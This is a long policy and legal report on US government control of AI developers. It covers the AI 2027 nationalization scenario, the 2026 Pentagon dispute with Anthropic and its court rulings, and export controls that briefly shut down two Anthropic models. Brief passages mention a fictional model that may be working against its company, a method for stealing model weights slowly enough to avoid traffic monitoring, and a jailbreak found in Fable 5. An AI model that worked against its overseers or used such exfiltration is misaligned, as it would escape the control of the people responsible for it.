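In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and presented the scenario as a best guess, without endorsing what the characters do. They later added that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

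The government takes control of OpenBrain gradually, usually after a shock.

| Month | What happens | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows officials a model that is almost as good as the best human hackers. | The president decides against nationalization for now and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract. |
| Later that month | China steals the model's weights. | Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. |
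| May 2027 | The president and his advisers conclude that AGI is probably imminent. | Everyone working on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months. |
| August 2027 | AI now dominates AI research. | Officials wiretap employees and draw up plans to use the DPA. |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. | A committee of company leaders and officials begins to manage OpenBrain jointly. |

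Advisers from the tech industry talk the president out of nationalization in February by warning that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". By October the government worries that the AI is untrustworthy, that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and that people will lose their jobs.

The DPA plan would be used if the American lead came under threat. The government would take data centers from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. The leading Chinese company has 10 percent, so OpenBrain would go from having twice as much compute as that company to having five times as much. All US companies together have 70 percent, so OpenBrain's American rivals would lose three-fifths of their compute.

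The real DPA no longer lets the government take property, so officials would need a less direct method. They could place priority orders with cloud companies and let OpenBrain use the computing time as a government contractor. A rival that used all its chips itself could probably refuse a priority order, so officials might need an allocation order. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar result, in which the government uses the DPA to monopolize the necessary computing power and nobody outside its project can train a leading model, even though the companies remain private.

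Concentrating chips in one company makes most sense if that company is clearly ahead. In the earlier scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. A later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Officials could then easily pick the wrong company, and would be taking chips from labs that were nearly as good.

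AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and others, has two endings. In the more hopeful one, a superintelligence serves the joint committee, which uses its power in a way that is "largely good for the world", according to a summary of the story. The government shares control with OpenBrain's leaders and never formally owns the company.

### Nationalization in a Senate bill

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program for advanced AI. The program would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill mentions nationalization only there and would not authorize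 anyone to carry it out.

Other parts of the bill would have more immediate effects on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. These companies would have to give the department their code, training data and weights if it requested them for the program, whereas Biden's order had required only reports. A company that refused could not release its model. The fine for violating either rule would be at least $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $10,000 for disobeying a DPA priority order.

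The ban on release would not stop a lab from using a model internally. A company like OpenBrain, which keeps its best models to itself to speed up its research, would probably have to submit them for testing but could go on using them in the meantime.

The senators wanted Congress to base regulation on test results. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As of June 2026 the bill was still in committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Trump meanwhile set up classified government testing by executive order, but the Brennan Center notes that developers take part voluntarily.

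### Could the government run what it took?

A takeover would be worth little if the researchers left. Aschenbrenner expected them to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to quit, but the DPA could not force them to accept these conditions. In AI 2027, the clearance rules push out some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but drops the idea after employees protest.

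Events in 2026 suggest that how real employees react would depend on what the government wanted. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that a Google deal with the Pentagon enraged some of the company's staff. But in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for an AI slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some of them might stay if the government took over their lab to make it safer, but leave if it did so to build weapons.

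Automation would make staff departures less damaging. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes its research on better methods ten times faster by June 2027, and losing every human researcher would halve that speed. After a takeover, the government could lose the entire staff and still make progress about five times faster than the staff could without AI. This example illustrates jhallard's argument that takeovers become easier as labs automate.

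Securing the weights would be difficult even if everyone cooperated. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on more than 100 interviews, describes all the leading US labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or other access there, and warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Because new management would not remove any spies, officials would have to screen the staff again and rebuild the computer systems while research continued. Merging the labs would also put all their secrets in one place.

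The government might also act too late to stop a company from sending its model abroad. AI 2027 describes how China could steal a model of about 3 terabytes. Some 25 servers each leak about 4 percent of the file, slowly enough to avoid a suspicious jump in traffic, and the theft still takes less than two hours. The company itself would not need to limit its traffic this way. It could send the whole model in 30 seconds if the data center could send out 100 gigabytes a second, as the scenario assumes, and the receiving end could keep up. Redwood Research's argument that a lab could not secretly move abroad therefore applies much more to its people and equipment than to its weights.

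Deletion is a smaller worry, because a company has little reason to destroy its most valuable property, especially when the government would have to pay for taking it. A lab that rents computing power also has working copies on other companies' machines, which would be hard to erase quickly. Sabotage by one employee may be more likely, since Aschenbrenner thought the labs' internal controls were so poor that an employee could "go rogue unnoticed". The best protection would be government staff inside the company beforehand. In AI 2027, they join the security team eight months before the White House considers replacing the chief executive.

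Taking control of the data centers would be slower. Officials would need a separate order for each cloud company a lab rents from. If a data center were abroad, the host government could block the order or take over the site itself. Aschenbrenner wanted all the big clusters built in the United States. He also thought the project would need allies, and proposed Britain, because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea, because of their role in making chips. Even an authoritarian government might need time to concentrate its computing power. In AI 2027, China starts in mid-2026 and sends more than 80 percent of its new chips to a single site, but by the following February that site has only 40 percent of the country's AI compute.

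The simplest solution would be to leave the company's own managers in charge, as Truman did in the steel mills. This depends on the managers being willing to cooperate, and if they are, the government could get much of what it wants through a contract.

### The case for partial control, and the reply

Convergence Analysis, a research group, similarly predicted in 2024 that as AI became more important to national security, the government would add controls one by one and use full nationalization only as a last resort. It called this "soft nationalization" and listed thirteen categories of possible measures. For example, officials could station inspectors inside labs, as they do at nuclear plants, or set up a joint management committee like the War Industries Board of the First World War. They could also appoint directors to a company's board or hold a special share with veto rights. The group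 used the term more broadly than the R Street Institute does, and it agreed with a reader who objected that contracts and light monitoring hardly count as nationalization.

The group mainly argues that the government has a few specific goals, such as getting military access and keeping the technology away from China, and can meet them without owning a lab. Ownership would also be very expensive. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and had built their AI labs into the rest of their businesses. Policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the American lead, so they would hesitate to end that competition. In the group's most extreme example, set in 2035, the government does buy a whole company, but it is a biotech startup whose AI can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups.

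*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* supports this view with examples from history. Armies cannot function without electricity, steel, explosives or computers, but the government mostly buys them from private companies and is often not the largest customer.

The government's actions in 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful use" of its models, as Platformer reported. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, partly because it worried that too little computing power would be left for the government. In June it barred foreigners from using another Anthropic model, and by July Trump was planning to discuss a government stake with the heads of AI companies, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants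 To Nationalize* (2026). The government did not take possession of a lab in any of these cases.

People who expect a takeover can reply that superintelligence would be more like a nuclear weapon than like electricity. Aschenbrenner points out that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* also found the nuclear comparison valid, and thought that the cost, secrecy and power involved could plausibly lead to something like nationalization. The two sides disagree partly about whether one company's model could become powerful enough to threaten the government. If it could, officials might not accept rules that the company could choose to break. The events of 2026 cannot settle this, because nobody had yet built such a model.

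The cost of a takeover could also fall. Several of Convergence Analysis's examples of government control involve companies in financial trouble: the railroad Conrail in 1976, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and General Motors in 2009. A crash in AI stocks could make a lab affordable, and the August 2026 proposal in Schneier on Security would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic in that situation.

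Partial control might also lead to full control, because many of the measures on Convergence Analysis's list would remove practical obstacles to a takeover. If officials had already screened the staff, helped guard the model weights and joined the board, they could take over the lab much more easily.

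## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if the company refused. Anthropic refused, and the government instead declared it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems, and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Two courts have ruled on the supply-chain designations, with opposite results, but no court has ruled on the DPA threat.

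### Two limits on Claude

Most of the facts below are undisputed and appear in Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

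Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had looser terms than those for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider rollout, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which required "any lawful use" language in all the department's contracts to buy AI services. Rozenshtein notes that it allowed 180 days for the change.

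Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law would not have met that concern. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

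The Pentagon objected mainly to Anthropic having a say in how the military used its models. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Michael described this as asking for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

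An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by questioning a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the episode to the contractor Palantir and the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the contractor's use of Claude.

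### From the threat to the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or might instead use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

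On February 26 Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to strong-arm the military. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed the department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

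That last sentence went much further than ending the Pentagon's own purchases. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, which are both military contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that the order, read literally, would have cut off the compute Anthropic needs to operate. They noted that Congress had passed a law to impose comparable restrictions on the Chinese telecom company Huawei. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this part of Hegseth's order.

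The ban also included some compulsion. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time. Neither man named a law that required Anthropic to help. Anthropic had already offered to help with a transition, so nobody found out whether the government could have forced it to.

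Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But negotiations continued, and on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

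### What other developers accepted

Anthropic was fairly isolated by then. Rozenshtein reported on February 25 that other leading AI companies had apparently agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to them for classified work.

The day after the ban, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified systems. It listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are very close to Anthropic's. OpenAI also said the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Amodei called the protections "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

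Endrias and Rozenshtein describe a debate about how much OpenAI's limits restrict the government. The published wording ties the limits to existing law and Pentagon policies, which the government can change. If the limits go no further than those rules, the two companies' terms differ mainly in who controls the limits, and the Pentagon's complaint about a private veto would explain why it accepted OpenAI's terms and rejected Anthropic's. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as Anthropic's, the government punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from a competitor.

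### What a DPA order could have demanded

Hegseth never issued a DPA order, so nobody knows exactly what it would have required. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. The order could have taken three main forms, and the government's case gets weaker with each.

The government would have had a strong legal basis for demanding priority access, but priority would not have solved the Pentagon's problem. The Pentagon would have received the same service sooner, with both limits still in the contract.

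Rozenshtein thought the most likely demand was for the same model without Anthropic's two terms. The government could have argued that Claude without those terms is the same product, with the same weights, so a priority order covers it. Anthropic could have insisted on its regular terms of sale unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise. The government could also have used the allocation power, and Rozenshtein thought that power's broad wording on "conditions" arguably favors the government.

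Anthropic would probably have answered that the limits are part of the service. It offers Claude to nobody without them, so the government would be demanding a new product. The government could have pointed out that Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military and offered to loosen them further, which makes the limits look more like ordinary bargaining points. Anthropic could have replied that these two limits had been in every version of its Pentagon terms. It could also have objected that Commerce's rules reserve allocation orders for shortages, and that the Pentagon wanted different terms rather than more Claude. The legal analyst Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein cites, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

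Claude's trained refusals would have remained. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

**A retrained model.** The government might therefore have ordered Anthropic to train Claude to stop refusing. It is unclear whether the act covers products that a company does not already make. According to Baker, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have both taken the view that it does. The word "capable" in Title I partly supports them, since a company is often capable of making things it has never sold. Baker replied that if Congress had wanted to force companies to make unfamiliar products, it should have said so clearly. The regulations also favor the narrower view, again unless Commerce directs otherwise.

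Whether a retrained Claude would count as a new product is also debatable. Anthropic later told the California court that it cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one, which suggests that a retrained Claude would be a new product. But training new models is Anthropic's normal business, and it had already made Claude Gov for national security customers, so the government could have argued that another custom model was the same kind of product. Rozenshtein adds that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which might describe retraining. Anthropic could have invoked the major questions doctrine and its freedom of speech in response.

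### The comparison with Apple

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. In both situations the government wanted a company to build something that would defeat a protection the company had deliberately put into its product. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one of the FBI's requests and wrote that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer".

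The government would have had clearer statutory authority against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that helps courts fill procedural gaps and does not itself authorize anyone to compel production. The DPA does authorize this, and it gives the government broad power to direct industry. The Apple cases therefore do not show that a retraining order would have failed, but they suggest that a judge might read even a broad power narrowly if the government used it to make a company work against its own product.

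Anthropic would have had little time to make these arguments. Disobeying a DPA order can be a crime, so Bullock expected the company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days.

### Essential and a risk at the same time

Hegseth threatened in a single meeting to treat Anthropic as essential to national security or as a danger to it. Judge Lin thought the two positions were inconsistent and counted the DPA threat as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Endrias and Rozenshtein agreed, and added that Hegseth's six-month transition left the supposedly dangerous product in military networks. They cited a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used it in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

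The two positions are easier to reconcile if the risk came from the conditions in the contract. A military that depends on a supplier has more reason to worry about that supplier's conditions, and it can either remove them or find another supplier. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have removed Anthropic's conditions, and designating the company a supply chain risk would have meant replacing it.

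They are much harder to reconcile if the risk was sabotage, as the Pentagon also claimed. A DPA order would have left the military relying on a company it had just forced to cooperate. An order to retrain Claude would have been even stranger, because the suspected saboteur would have had to build the next model.

Hegseth may also have wanted only to threaten to use the power. Rozenshtein argued that a credible threat did not need to succeed in court, and that the legal uncertainty may have been the point. Anthropic kept both limits. Other developers accepted the Pentagon's terms, but this is weak evidence that the threat worked on them, since several had reportedly agreed before it became public. Fear of a designation may have had more effect. Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members worried about becoming the next target.

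Threatening a company also weakens the government's position in court. If Hegseth had made the designation without threatening Anthropic first, Judge Lin would have had one less reason to doubt the government's motives.

### Two designations under two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes at once. Congress let only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, review actions under the newer law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

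| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense law Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
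| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25 |

Under either law, the department must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of these powers before 2026, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. No court had interpreted either law, and they knew of no American company the government had designated.

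The first rulings differed. On March 26 Judge Lin blocked the 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. On April 8 a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

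Also in April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model and shared it with government partners. The White House discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Judge Lin later noted that the government had not explained why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

### The August ruling for Anthropic

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. The strongest evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, which contained the government's whole rationale for the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

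The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the criticism, and Judge Lin found that it had not proved this. Both limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Government lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company.

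The 3252 designation also failed under the statute itself, which Judge Lin read as covering hidden attacks by hostile parties. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael had warned that the company could disable or change Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic gave evidence that a model does not change after the military installs it and that the company cannot access it. The government did not rebut this evidence. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The government then argued that a future version might be "poisoned", a risk that applies to many software suppliers.

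The process also had problems. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the memo, one business day after Hegseth announced the result and while still negotiating with Anthropic. The department told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, listed several ordinary options: ending contracts, declining to renew them, telling particular contractors not to use Anthropic, or seeking to debar the company through the normal process.

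Anthropic cited *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his authority, though the company had argued the point only briefly. Choosing what the government buys is also much closer to ordinary executive work than running a private company's steel mills. *Youngstown* may therefore protect a developer better against a presidential takeover than against an order that agencies stop using its products.

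*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. It argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, including some from former military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

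### The September ruling for the Pentagon

The judges' questions at the May hearing had suggested a split. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and that Judge Gregory Katsas worried it might not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen Henderson criticized Hegseth's decision.

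On September 25 the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Katsas writing for the majority. The majority started from the words "any person" and "manipulate". It reasoned that Anthropic is a person and shapes Claude's behavior through training, so if that training makes Claude refuse a military task, Anthropic has manipulated the product in a way that denies the military its use. The majority assumed that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

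The majority also responded to the evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a model after the military installs it, saying that the Pentagon will need newer versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Henderson, in dissent, thought that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so should cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which gives the majority some support. But under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably designate any leading developer, provided it also made the required findings. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black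 box" model. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

### Why the results differ

The different statutes explain much of the outcome. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. A company that openly insists on a contract term does not look like an adversary committing sabotage, but under the broader definition it can be a person whose restrictions stop a product from doing something.

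The two courts also reviewed different actions. Judge Lin reviewed Trump's ban on all federal use and Hegseth's order to contractors, which made the government's conduct look more like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

The two courts did disagree on the Constitution, however. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. The government could have had both motives, so the outcome depended heavily on what each court required it to prove. Judge Lin required it to show that it would have taken the same measures because of the refusal alone.

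The two courts also disagreed about notice. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that it did not receive the formal determination until March 19, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it. Judge Lin found no emergency that justified acting before giving notice, and she did not accept that more information could have made no difference. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency. It also reasoned that earlier notice would not have helped, because Anthropic had since had its chance to respond and Hegseth had turned the company down on June 3.

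### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all its active judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The company also argues that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Judge Lin's decision.

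Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress's statements suggest the law was about different threats. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had joined a brief for Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

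The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Judge Lin's ruling still lets those contractors use Claude in the rest of their business.

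## Control of model releases since June 2026

While Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in court over the supply-chain designations, other parts of the government began to influence which models developers released, when, and to whom. They used a voluntary review program and a Commerce Department export-control directive, and did not take possession of anything.

### The voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then set a threshold and decide which models were "covered frontier models". Biden's 2023 reporting requirement had instead used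 a public threshold based on computation.

The agencies also had to design a framework through which a developer could choose to do three things:

- Ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

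The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than that. If a developer finished a model on September 1, gave the government the full 30 days, and then gave its partners another month to fix their software, the public would get the model at the end of October. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, which the administration shortened after lobbying.

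The order also disclaims any power to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this clause applies only to the section on the review. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so Commerce could use its export-control powers ten days later without violating the order.

Some critics thought the order was too lenient on companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the voluntary review a "free pass", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

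### Systems that a vendor cannot switch off

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum for the military and intelligence agencies. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had raised the same fear about Claude, and Anthropic had disputed it.

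As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers work those companies do as subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

It is unclear whether a usage limit like Anthropic's would violate the memorandum. Chatham House describes the memorandum as an instruction to end contracts with companies that limit how the government uses their technology, which is a plausible reading of "prevent use of". But the memorandum is about a company's "capability" to prevent use, and a contract term against mass surveillance does not physically stop anyone from using a model. A model trained to refuse certain military requests would fit the wording better.

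The memorandum affects only companies that want to work for these agencies, but many already did when it was issued. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum notes that eight leading AI companies had agreed in May to deploy their products on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a much smaller group. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

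At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

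Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, people sign up for such services with an email address and a form that does not ask for their nationality. They can also disguise their location with ordinary software. Even perfect location checks would not have identified every foreign user, because the directive applied to foreigners in the United States as well as those abroad.

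The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the directive. Both accounts begin with a third party, reportedly Amazon, finding a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out this account alongside Anthropic's. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports another official account, which attributes the controls to the company's "recklessness" in responding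 to the concerns.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Amodei had called that same month for the government to have power to block dangerous models, but Anthropic objected that the directive did not come from a transparent process set out in law.

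In an open letter, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the directive had taken useful tools away from defenders. The letter supports Anthropic's claim about what other models can do, but it does not establish how serious this jailbreak was. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

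On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a select group of trusted American companies and agencies. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the directive on both models. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that this followed a Commerce review of the national security concerns. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on who else should get Mythos 5, so it did not fully regain its earlier freedom to choose.

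Allies noticed how quickly they had lost access. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it days later. The former British armed forces minister Al Carns complained that a foreign government had turned off the world's leading model while British hospitals were testing it.

### How a letter can bind one company

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The process has four steps:

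1. **Identify the technology.** The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* has the president lead several departments in identifying new technologies that are essential to national security.
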